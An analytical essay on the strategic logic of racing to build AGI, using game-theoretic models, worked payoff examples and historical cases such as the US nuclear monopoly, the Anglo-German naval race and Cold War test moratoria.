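Everyone in these models takes part in the race, but whether a state should race at all depends on which of the four basic games it is playing. People who favour racing to AGI usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view before criticising it. The view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a hostile state with this power would be a grave threat, and that some rival is racing or soon will be.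 In their version of the game, each side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also find that countries will tend to accelerate as long as the gains from being first exceed the perceived risks of hurrying. But their basic model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, and the countries choose only how fast to go, so it can't show whether both would be better off if nobody built it.

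In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept the main assumption behind racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but conclude that this is a reason not to race. If the system would let its owner overpower a nuclear-armed state, that state has a strong reason to attack the project or steal from it before it succeeds. Losing control of the system would be disastrous for the country that built it, and control would be harder to keep because a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop new safety methods. Even if the system obeyed its owners, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

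Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides should prefer mutual restraint, which makes the race a trust dilemma. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so they think verification can be far from perfect and still be enough.

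Whether a country should stop building superintelligence depends on what its rivals would do as well as on the danger. Suppose the United States thinks that building it has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, an outcome it considers equally bad. A government concerned only with survival would build. It would hold back only if an agreement, or its own restraint, brought the chance of China building below 10%.

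*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be for building alone to be worse than mutual restraint. If nobody builds, each side gets 0. A side that builds alone gains W if its AI is safe and loses D if it isn't. Building alone is therefore worse when the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), which is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race.

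The worse it is to lose, the more trust restraint requires. Suppose the value of winning (W) is 1, the harm from a disaster (D) is 9, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the harm from losing the race is 1, holding back is worthwhile when the chance that the rival does the same is above 44%. If the harm from losing is 3, that chance must be above 62%. People who fear a rival's victory may therefore be in a trust dilemma and still have good reason to race.

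Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma in three steps. They first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing increases many risks that better technical safety would not remove, such as preventive war or the deliberate misuse of AI. Laws and institutions also take time to adapt, and testing an AI for danger has little value if competition prevents the developer from stopping. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival that is only slightly behind may still be able to defend itself, and could catch up by stealing the leader's model. That makes racing alone and mutual restraint equally good. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mainly for the benefits of cooperation. Someone who thinks cooperation with China would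 achieve little therefore need not accept their conclusion, even if they agree with everything the paper says about the dangers of racing.

They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes others more likely to do so. In 2025 they also denied that a race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems.

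### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, in a contest that depends partly on luck. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both states C. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival. The result also depends on how far ahead the leader is and how uncertain the technology is.

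They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. They base the 15% on surveys, including one in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those researchers estimated the danger from advanced AI in general, not the danger that racing adds, so the 15% is better treated as an assumption than a measurement.

"Pausing" has an unusual meaning here. A state that pauses takes full precautions and continues more slowly, so even when both pause, one of them eventually wins safely. The model has four possible results:

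| World | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe is so costly that neither wants to race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to do what the other does |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader is well ahead, and the laggard fears catastrophe too little |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival winning outweighs fear of catastrophe |

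Subversion is possible only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice, losing is worth nothing, and the technology is as uncertain as in Roussel and colleagues' main case. Their formulas imply that both states race if C is below about 1, and both pause if it is above about 3.7. In between, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The risk of catastrophe is then 5%, compared with 15% if both race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models risky technology races, suggests that some laggards would be more careful. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

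### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and simplifies Roussel and colleagues' model. Two equal states each win half the time if they make the same choice, and a state that races alone wins 90% of the time. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C.

If both states pause, each gets 0.5. A state that races alone gets 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or 0.765 − 0.135C. This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2, so mutual pausing is stable once a catastrophe is about twice as bad as a safe win is good. A state that pauses while its rival races gets 0.1 − 0.135C, and if both race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing against a racer is better only if C is above about 22. This threshold is much higher because the racer usually wins anyway, so pausing alone reduces the total risk only from 15% to 13.5%.

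Now suppose countermeasures make a safe loss less harmful, so that it is worth 0.5.

| | Safe loss worth 0 | Safe loss worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Race alone | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.815 − 0.135C |
| Pause alone | 0.1 − 0.135C | 0.483 − 0.135C |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.638 − 0.15C |
| Mutual pausing is stable if C is above | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Pausing against a racer pays if C is above | 21.7 | 10.3 |
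| Chance that the rival pauses needed to justify pausing, if C = 5 | 38% | 12% |

The countermeasures make mutual pausing stable under a wider range of conditions and reduce the trust it requires, though they rarely make it sensible to pause when a rival is known to be racing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a policy of this kind in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to become more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the race takes.

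Countermeasures against the catastrophe itself can have the opposite effect. Suppose C is 3 and both states pause, so each gets 0.5. If better defences against uncontrolled AI halve C to 1.5, mutual pausing is no longer stable, so both states race and each gets only 0.2. The defences still help if the states would have raced anyway.

### Testing the assumptions

The example assumes that a catastrophe harms both states equally. That is plausible for an AI that escapes all human control, but less so for an accident inside one country or a coup by the people who run the project. If the harm falls only on the state that causes it, the threshold for pausing while the other state races drops from about 22 to 4.3, because a state can then avoid the danger completely by pausing. A shared danger gives both states a reason to agree to pause, but makes pausing alone less attractive.

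Abstaining in the strict sense also differs from what Roussel and colleagues call pausing, because a state that doesn't build at all can't win the race safely. In the example, if the rival is certain to race and its risk stays at 15%, abstaining is always worse than racing, however large C is. But Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that the risk would fall, since a leader with no close rival takes full precautions. If the rival slowed down enough to cut its risk to 5%, abstaining would be better than racing when C was above 4.25. The case for unilateral restraint therefore depends heavily on whether the rival becomes more careful when it is no longer under pressure.

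Both states also have to see the danger. If one believes C is 5 and the other believes it is 1, the second will race whatever happens. If the first knows this, it will race too, because 5 is well below 22. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern has been growing, citing open letters, polls of Americans, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the American AI plan published that July had "Winning the Race" in its title. Most of this evidence is Western, and China would also have to be worried for the two states to reach an agreement.

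A pause is easier to trust if outsiders can check it. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that other countries could observe from a distance. They recommend keeping these away from military computers, so that inspectors would learn fewer secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that better algorithms may eventually make such large facilities unnecessary. The kind of pause that Roussel and colleagues model would be harder to verify than a ban, because both sides would keep developing AI and inspectors would have to judge how carefully they did so.

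The example depends most on the assumption that safety slows development. In Roussel and colleagues' main case, a lone racer wins about 82% of the time against an equal instead of 90%, and that change alone lowers the upper threshold from about 22 to 9. If a lone racer won only 60% of the time, both thresholds would be below 0.5, and pausing would be the best choice for almost anyone who took the risk seriously. Safety methods that slow development only slightly, and that a rival could also use, might therefore encourage restraint more than a large reduction in the winner's advantage would.

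Some people who favour racing question the trade-off, arguing that faster progress gives safety researchers more advanced systems to study and that those systems can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a more dangerous one replaces it. This is a good reply if safety research is limited by time, but it is weaker if the most important problems appear only in systems that nobody has built yet.

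## Competing to win: when a lead reduces danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who is far enough ahead takes full precautions, so a large lead makes everyone safer. Competitive investment could also reduce danger because a lead may deter a rival from using the technology, end the race before the technology gets worse, keep other countries from joining, or let the leader set terms. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and a lead large enough to achieve one of these effects may not achieve another.

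### Deterring an attack

Arlt, in a thesis comparing formal models of arms races, works through one that Branislav Slantchev published in 2005. One state holds a territory and a challenger wants it. The holder doesn't know how much the challenger values the territory, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both can arm, and if the holder then refuses to give way, the challenger attacks only if its valuation is at least

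c × (1 + m₁/(λm₂)).

In this model, c is what the challenger loses by fighting, m₁ and m₂ are the arms of the holder and the challenger, and λ is how effective a unit of arms is in attack relative to defence. If c is 0.2, λ is 0.8 and the two have equal arms, the challenger attacks if it values the territory at 0.45 or more. If the holder has twice as many arms, the threshold rises to 0.7. With equal arms and a holder able to retaliate enough to double c to 0.4, the threshold is 0.9. With these numbers, the ability to retaliate deters more challengers than a two-to-one lead does. A state that wants only to deter may therefore need enough weapons to retaliate, but not a lead.

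Deterrence is harder to maintain when two states must choose their forces without seeing each other's choices. In a model by Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, which Arlt also describes, states arm at a low, middle or high level, and attacking is worthwhile only for a state at the high level facing one at the low level. No fixed pair of choices lasts. If both states are at the high level, either can save money by dropping to the middle without being attacked. If both are at the middle, either can save by dropping to low. If both are low, either can jump to high and conquer the other. So each state varies its forces unpredictably, and war sometimes breaks out because one is high while the other is low. In Robert Powell's 1993 model, the states take turns and see each other's forces. Both buy just enough to deter an attack, and there is no war except under extreme assumptions.

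In 1984, Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that a nuclear arms race can lead to peace by giving both sides enough missiles to retaliate, and that some kinds of disarmament can lead to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation* replaces their assumptions about when a government would launch a nuclear attack with alternatives, and finds that under most of these an arms race is unlikely to produce a stable peace.

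### Kydd's model of the hawkish view

Hawks often argue that arms races are a symptom of conflict and can even help to settle it. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000) models this view as a game. Two states disagree about how to divide something. One makes an offer, both arm, the same state makes a second offer, and then either can attack. The winner of a war takes everything in dispute, but both states suffer losses from fighting.

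A simplified version shows how arms affect the bargain. Suppose state 1 has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the prize. State 1 then prefers war to any share below 50%, and state 2 prefers war to letting state 1 have more than 70%. Any division between those limits is better for both than fighting. If state 1 holds 40%, it can credibly threaten war and demand 70%. State 2 can prevent this by arming until state 1's chance of winning falls to 50%, because state 1 would then accept 40%. If state 2 can afford to push that chance below 30%, it can credibly threaten war itself and demand more than its current 60%.

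If both states know what the other can afford, they foresee all of this, agree on a division at the start and arm only enough to maintain it. A race can happen when state 2 doesn't know whether state 1 is rich enough to sustain a build-up. State 1 demands a larger share whether it is rich or poor. If state 2 is sceptical, it refuses, and the arming that follows reveals whether state 1 is rich, because a poor state can afford only to defend what it already has. The two then reach a bargain that reflects their real strength. If state 2 is more trusting, it gives way and there is no race, though state 1 may have been bluffing. In this model, arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed, but war doesn't break out in any of these cases. Kydd concludes that arms races need not make war more likely and may make it less likely by reducing uncertainty.

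In the model, competitive investment has a useful function that Richardson's equations leave out. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* tests a similar idea statistically and finds, as expected, that races are most likely where states are competing over something important. But the peaceful ending depends on the assumptions that the states can divide the prize in any proportion, that they can see each other's forces before deciding whether to fight, and that neither gains by striking first. Kydd's own 1997 model combined uncertainty with a first-strike advantage, and arms races in it led to war. In Slantchev's model, where the states can't divide the territory, a race can end in peace or war. A technology that let its first owner dominate everyone else would also be hard to divide.

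### Racing early and keeping the field small

Some defenders of racing argue that it can make sense to start a race now if you expect to win it and a more dangerous race is otherwise inevitable. Suppose a race today carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a race in twenty years, with more destructive weapons, carries 20%. If the later race is certain to happen unless someone wins the early one, racing now lowers the total risk as long as it has more than a 25% chance of preventing the later race. If the later race is only 50% likely without an early one, and an inconclusive early race would make it certain, the required chance rises to 75%. If the later race is less than 25% likely without an early one, racing now can't reduce the total risk. The argument therefore depends mostly on how likely the later race is, which people in the middle of a rivalry judge poorly.

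In AI, one argument for competing is that it is safer to find powerful algorithms while computers are still weak, because mistakes then do limited damage and researchers can learn from them. Algorithms found later would immediately run on enormous amounts of hardware. But competition in AI also pays for better hardware, so racing may make both arrive sooner.

Racing early may also keep down the number of competitors, which makes agreements between them more likely to hold. If each party has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the agreement has a 90% chance of holding with two parties, 77% with five and 60% with ten. Scientific advances make a technology easier to develop even if nobody is developing it, so many countries may be able to join a race that starts late. An early leader can make it harder for others to enter, and the leaders may later agree to slow down and work together against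 newcomers. Leaders can also protect other countries so they don't need the weapon themselves, as the United States has done for its allies. All this works only if the leader can keep its technology to itself.

A leader may be able to discourage entrants without building many weapons. It could develop the technology, train people and show that it could produce the weapon in quantity, but deploy only harmless applications. This resembles hedged abstention, except that the aim is to stay visibly ahead. A government that treats development and deployment as a series of steps can stop at any of them, but it has to keep its experts employed or its threat to go further will lose credibility.

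A display of capacity can also backfire. Suppose entering a race costs 2 and the prize is worth 10, so a country will enter if it thinks its chance of winning is above 20%. A demonstration that makes the prize look three times as valuable lowers the required chance to about 7%. The demonstration then deters entry only if it also convinces the country that its chance is lower than that, which requires the country to believe that the leader's advantage will last. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in 1957, is the standard example of a display that made a rival try harder.

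### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, which is about as large a lead as any country is likely to get. In *Nuclear monopoly* (2000), Quester asks why it didn't use this advantage. It could destroy Soviet cities without fear of nuclear retaliation, so it could arguably have demanded disarmament or even democracy, and prevented other countries from getting the bomb. Quester summarized the idea as "imposing rather than proposing the Baruch Plan" (quoted in Gallucci, *A Question of Strategic Nuclear Weapons Policy*, 2002).

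In 1946 the American Baruch Plan proposed giving an international authority sole control over atomic energy worldwide, with enforcement powers that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it, and a New York Review of Books review of McGeorge Bundy's history of nuclear policy describes no serious negotiation after that. Some of the plan's supporters were scientists who thought nothing weaker could keep the world safe, but others saw the bomb as a "winning weapon" and so hoped the Soviet Union would refuse. A country can use its lead to set terms only if it is willing to give up the lead in return, and part of the American government was unwilling to do that.

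Several well-known people considered going further, to preventive war. According to Blackwell, in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Quester's list of its advocates includes Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Leo Szilard, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell hoped to prevent a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and he would have carried out the threat. He later favoured much greater accommodation with the communist countries. Quester thinks this may have been consistent, since a threat that posed little danger to the side making it in 1946 could destroy both sides ten years later.

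The threat might not have worked. Quester thinks a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood, and if Soviet leaders thought so too, they had no reason to give in. The United States also had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. It would have struggled to find the right targets, because American intelligence on the Soviet bomb programme was poor. Vince Houghton's explanation, as Jackson summarises it in *Book Review Roundtable*, is that Groves had run a highly centralised intelligence effort against Germany and nobody did the same against the Soviet Union.

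Even a successful attack would have had to be repeated or followed by an occupation. Blackwell quotes Quester as judging preventive war "much less than the once-and-for-all solution". Gallucci complains that Quester too often lumps together very different uses of the monopoly, from firmer diplomacy to a nuclear strike. The distinction matters because the evidence against a strike is much stronger than the evidence against firmer diplomacy, which the American government barely tried.

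The monopoly is therefore a poor example of a lead that ended a race. It lasted four years, and the United States obtained neither international control nor a Soviet promise not to build. Still, a preventive war would have killed a great many people to avert the nuclear war Russell feared, which deterrence, with some luck, has averted so far.

### The Anglo-German naval race

Britain won its naval race with Germany, but within a few years the two countries were at war. From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz hoped would be strong enough to make Britain avoid a fight. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete. Because Britain had the most older battleships, this also gave Germany a chance to compete on more equal terms. Britain then outbuilt Germany, which turned back to its army in 1912. When war began in 1914, Britain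 had roughly three modern capital ships for every two German ones.

Britain's naval lead was useful in the First World War, when the German navy could not break the British blockade and Germany never tried to invade Britain. But the lead didn't prevent the war, because German planners expected to win on land by defeating France quickly, before British sea power could have much effect. They most feared the Russian army, which they expected to be too strong for them by about 1917. A lead in one kind of weapon does little to deter a rival that thinks it can win with another.

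It is harder to say whether the naval race helped to cause the war. The race encouraged Britain to settle its disputes with France and Russia, which made Britain more likely to join a war on the continent. But the July crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans, two years after the race had slackened, and Germany was not acting to keep its fleet from falling further behind. The case doesn't show that winning a race provokes the loser, and a smaller British fleet would probably have made the war more dangerous for Britain.

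### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have counted how often arms races end in war, since individual cases can't show this. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes. For each one he multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth, so the result would be high only if both had been arming quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, and only 3 of the other 71.

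Those figures looked too good, and other researchers soon found problems. Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, which supplied most of his wars. Some pairs, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, joined a war that was already going on. His index could probably also be high when only one side was arming. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the result for disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970 and found a difference small enough to be chance. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried different combinations of measures and lists of disputes, and found a significant link in all of them. One of those combinations used Diehl's measure with a larger set of disputes:

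| | Disputes | War after an arms race | War without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If there were no link, a difference as large as Sample's would arise by chance about three times in ten thousand. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars changed the result little. Sample also found that in many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful, the two countries were at war within five years. A more recent count of 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals found similar proportions, although its measure of build-ups is still provisional. War followed 20 of the 95 confrontations that came after a mutual build-up (21%) and 180 of the other 2,229 (8%). In these later counts, most arms races did not lead to war, and most of the wars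 broke out without an arms race beforehand.

The counts include only disputes that occurred, so they are a bad test of whether racing deters disputes. Suppose 100 pairs of countries race and 100 don't. Racing deters most disputes, so the racing pairs have 20 disputes and 5 wars, while the others have 80 disputes and 8 wars. A researcher who looks only at disputes would find that 25% led to war among the racing pairs and 10% among the others, and would conclude that racing is dangerous, even though the racing pairs had fewer wars. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, point out this flaw in earlier studies. They instead identified arms races between established rivals, whether or not a dispute followed, and still found that disputes and wars were more likely when the rivals were racing. This is better evidence against the hawkish view than the earlier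 counts.

The evidence still doesn't prove that the races caused the wars. Rivals may race because they expect to fight, in which case the race is an early warning of war. Comparing only rivals helps, but some rivalries are more bitter than others. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) wanted researchers to test whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious, and the question is still open. Nioutsikos, who studies Greece and Turkey, adds that motives distinguish an arms race from two simultaneous build-ups, and that they are hard to measure.

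*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) covers 161 countries over 75 years. It finds no increase in conflict in the first few years after a country raises military spending. Ten years after a 12% rise, the average size of a yearly change, conflict is about 2% less likely. That is a fall of about half a percentage point, since countries were in conflict in 26% of the years studied. The reduction comes from civil conflicts, with no discernible effect on wars between states. An analysis of pairs of countries also finds no significant effect on direct conflict between the two, but some reduction when it includes cases in which one country backs the other's enemies. That analysis covers only 61 conflicts. Democracies that spend more have less conflict later, and autocracies slightly more. Higher spending also makes the wars that do happen deadlier. For a country considering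 an arms race, this is only weak evidence for deterrence and against quick escalation, because most of the spending increases weren't part of a race.

Even a strong link between arms races and war wouldn't settle what a particular country should do. Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that arming can be a state's best policy even if it provokes a war, because the alternative may be worse. The dangerous build-ups are those that don't suit the state's situation. A threatened country needs to know what would happen if it didn't arm, and the average outcome across all disputes is only a rough guide to that.

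### Striking before the leader wins

The main reply to the case for racing is that a rival who expects to lose may attack first. Katzke and Futerman make this argument about superintelligence. Suppose a rival values an immediate attack at 0.2, on a scale where 1 is everything in dispute. If it waits, it expects to keep 0.1 if the leader's project succeeds and 0.5 if it fails. It does better to attack if it thinks the project has more than a 75% chance of success. The leader could prevent this by promising the rival a share of 0.25 whatever happens, but once the leader has won, nothing forces it to keep the promise.

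By the same numbers, a lead that discourages newcomers may also provoke the closest rival. Newcomers are less likely to enter if they think the leader will win, but a rival that thinks so may decide it has to act now. The leader can avoid this if the rival would feel safe even after losing, and James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons provide that safety. He doubts that AGI would allow a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence, because nobody could test such a complex operation in advance and the other side could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep critical systems off networks. If he is right, even a country with an enormous lead in AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear power, so the leader gains less by winning and the rival has less reason to attack.

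However, Mueller and Brundage both warn in the same collection that a government might strike because it wrongly believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Preventive attacks have also had mixed results, even against easier targets than a rival great power. Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Since every large project is vulnerable, they think no state can win outright. They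 call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They suggest making it more stable by, for example, building data centres far from cities and making clear how sabotage would escalate.

The analogy is imperfect because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, while a state would have to sabotage a rival's research before it succeeds. Critics have objected that the threshold is unclear and that a government might discover too late that its rival had crossed it. The sabotage would also have to be very reliable. If a project costs 2 and success is worth 10, the threat of sabotage makes the project not worth starting only if sabotage would work more than 80% of the time. The arrangement also depends on data centres staying exposed to sabotage.

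Covert sabotage is also hard to deter by threatening punishment, since the victim may not know who was responsible, and an ordinary technical failure might look like an attack. Mutual sabotage could still slow a race between two states that watch each other closely. But it gives a leader little time to spend on safety, because the rival has more reason to attack the leader's project as it seems to get closer to success.

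## Whether rivals answer unilateral restraint

When a government gives up a weapon before its rival does, it hopes that the rival will follow, or that it won't matter much if the rival doesn't. The rival might follow for three reasons. It has less to fear, which matters most in a trust dilemma, where each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. It learns something about the government's intentions, as long as a more aggressive government would have acted differently. And it can take a matching step immediately, without years of negotiation.

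The political scientist Mulford Sibley, whom the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz quoted in the 1960s, pointed out that arms races already spread through unilateral steps. The superpowers had never agreed to build more missiles, and each had responded to the other. Sibley asked whether unilateral steps towards peace could work as well as unilateral arming had. One reason for doubt is that restraint puts less pressure on a rival than arming does. A government that ignores its rival's build-up may lose a war, but it can ignore its rival's restraint without any immediate loss and may gain an advantage.

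### Osgood's scheme

The psychologist Charles Osgood devised a plan, called GRIT ("graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction"), for how a government might start such a process without much risk. In *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, Bunn (2023) describes how it works. The government first announces that it wants to reduce tension, then takes a step large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It invites the rival to respond but doesn't demand anything specific, because a suspicious rival would probably think any particular demand excessive. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If not, the government keeps taking small steps until the change of policy is impossible to deny. If the rival does something hostile, the government responds firmly enough to show that it isn't weak, but not so strongly that it ends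 the process.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes further rules from Osgood's 1962 book. The steps should cover different fields and places, and the rival shouldn't be able to predict them. The government should announce each step before carrying it out. It also has to be sincere, because allies and enemies would soon notice if it weren't.

A hostile rival may give nothing in return for a concession, so Osgood proposed keeping the early steps small. A government that scraps 100 missiles at once may end up 100 behind. If it scraps five at a time and takes no larger step until the rival responds, four unanswered steps leave it only 20 behind. This protects it against a rival that is hostile from the start, but helps less against a patient one, which could match the small steps and then cheat on a large one.

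A rival also learns little about a government's intentions from small steps. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the government is sincere, and that a sincere government would certainly take the step. If an insincere government would take it 90% of the time, because it gives up almost nothing by doing so, seeing the step raises the rival's estimate only to 32%. If an insincere government would take it 20% of the time, the estimate rises to 68%. Repeated small steps can still persuade the rival, but slowly. If the 90% figure applies separately to each step, the rival would have to see nine of them before it thought the government was more likely than not to be sincere.

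This is a problem for GRIT because Osgood wanted its steps to be reversible, as Bunn explains in an article for the Belfer Center. A step that a government can easily take back is unconvincing for the same reason that it is safe. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) compare three unilateral initiatives and recommend that a government hoping for a reply choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse.

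### Nuclear tests and withdrawals

The Cold War provides four well-documented cases in which one nuclear superpower held back first:

| | What it gave up | What it kept | What the other side could check | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1958 | All nuclear tests | Its arsenal and the ability to resume | Tests in the atmosphere; the two sides disagreed about underground tests | Joined after seven months |
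| United States, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere | Underground tests | Tests in the atmosphere | Paused its own tests and signed a treaty within two months |
| Soviet Union, 1985 | All nuclear tests | Its arsenal and the ability to resume | No agreed inspections | Carried out more than 20 tests |
| United States, 1991 | Most of its short-range nuclear weapons | Its long-range forces, some bombs in Europe and some stored warheads | No agreed inspections | Announced similar cuts eight days later |

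According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the Soviet announcement in March 1958 put the American government under great political pressure. But President Eisenhower didn't respond until he had some evidence that a test ban was enforceable. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries carried out last-minute tests before the moratorium began.

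The moratorium on nuclear testing lasted almost three years. Negotiations for a permanent ban stalled over inspections, and relations worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resumed testing under pressure from his military. The series included the largest nuclear explosion ever, of more than 50 megatons, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere until the following spring. A series as large as the Soviet one takes preparation, so the Soviet Union had probably gained several months on the United States before announcing that it would resume testing.

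That was a small advantage between two countries with large arsenals, but the collapse of the moratorium did lasting damage to trust. More than twenty years later, Jack Matlock, who worked in the Reagan administration and later became ambassador in Moscow, found his colleagues determined "never to be taken in again".

President Kennedy had more success in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when he announced that the United States would suspend atmospheric tests. His staff had consulted Soviet officials informally beforehand. The Soviet government printed the speech in full in its main newspapers and paused its own tests without announcing it. Within ten days, Bunn writes, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground. Over the following months, without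 detailed negotiations or verification, both superpowers announced cuts to their military budgets and their production of nuclear material, and moved a few troops back from the front lines in Central Europe.

Bunn thinks that Kennedy drew on Osgood's ideas. But Clinton St. Quarterly reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he hadn't heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind. The exchange of concessions therefore wasn't a planned trial of Osgood's scheme, though it shows that such steps can quickly follow one another. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought the exchange stalled that autumn because public hopes were rising too fast for the American government, West Germany was objecting and an election was approaching.

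Conditions also favoured Kennedy's suspension. Both superpowers worried about other countries getting nuclear weapons, the Americans mostly about China and the Soviets mostly about West Germany. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the American government had proposed banning all but underground tests, so Khrushchev had a draft solution when he decided he wanted one. Neither side gave up much, since both could keep developing weapons through underground tests. Burr and Montford conclude that the resulting treaty was a success for public health but made underground testing routine.

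Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium came closer to Osgood's idea of persisting without an answer. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the United States kept testing. American officials thought the Soviet Union had carried out an unusually large number of tests just beforehand and so lost little by stopping. The United States was also still developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union was finishing a more limited programme. Gorbachev told Reagan about the moratorium by letter only a day before announcing it publicly, which made it look like propaganda. The suspicion had some basis, since Bidgood and Revill cite a 1986 Soviet document that discusses how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons.

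The American government could have judged Gorbachev correctly and still refused to stop testing. In December 1985 Reagan decided that the United States would have to test nuclear weapons for as long as it relied on them for its security. A government with that view prefers to test whatever its rival does, so the two sides were close to deadlock on this issue, and more evidence of Soviet sincerity wouldn't have changed the result.

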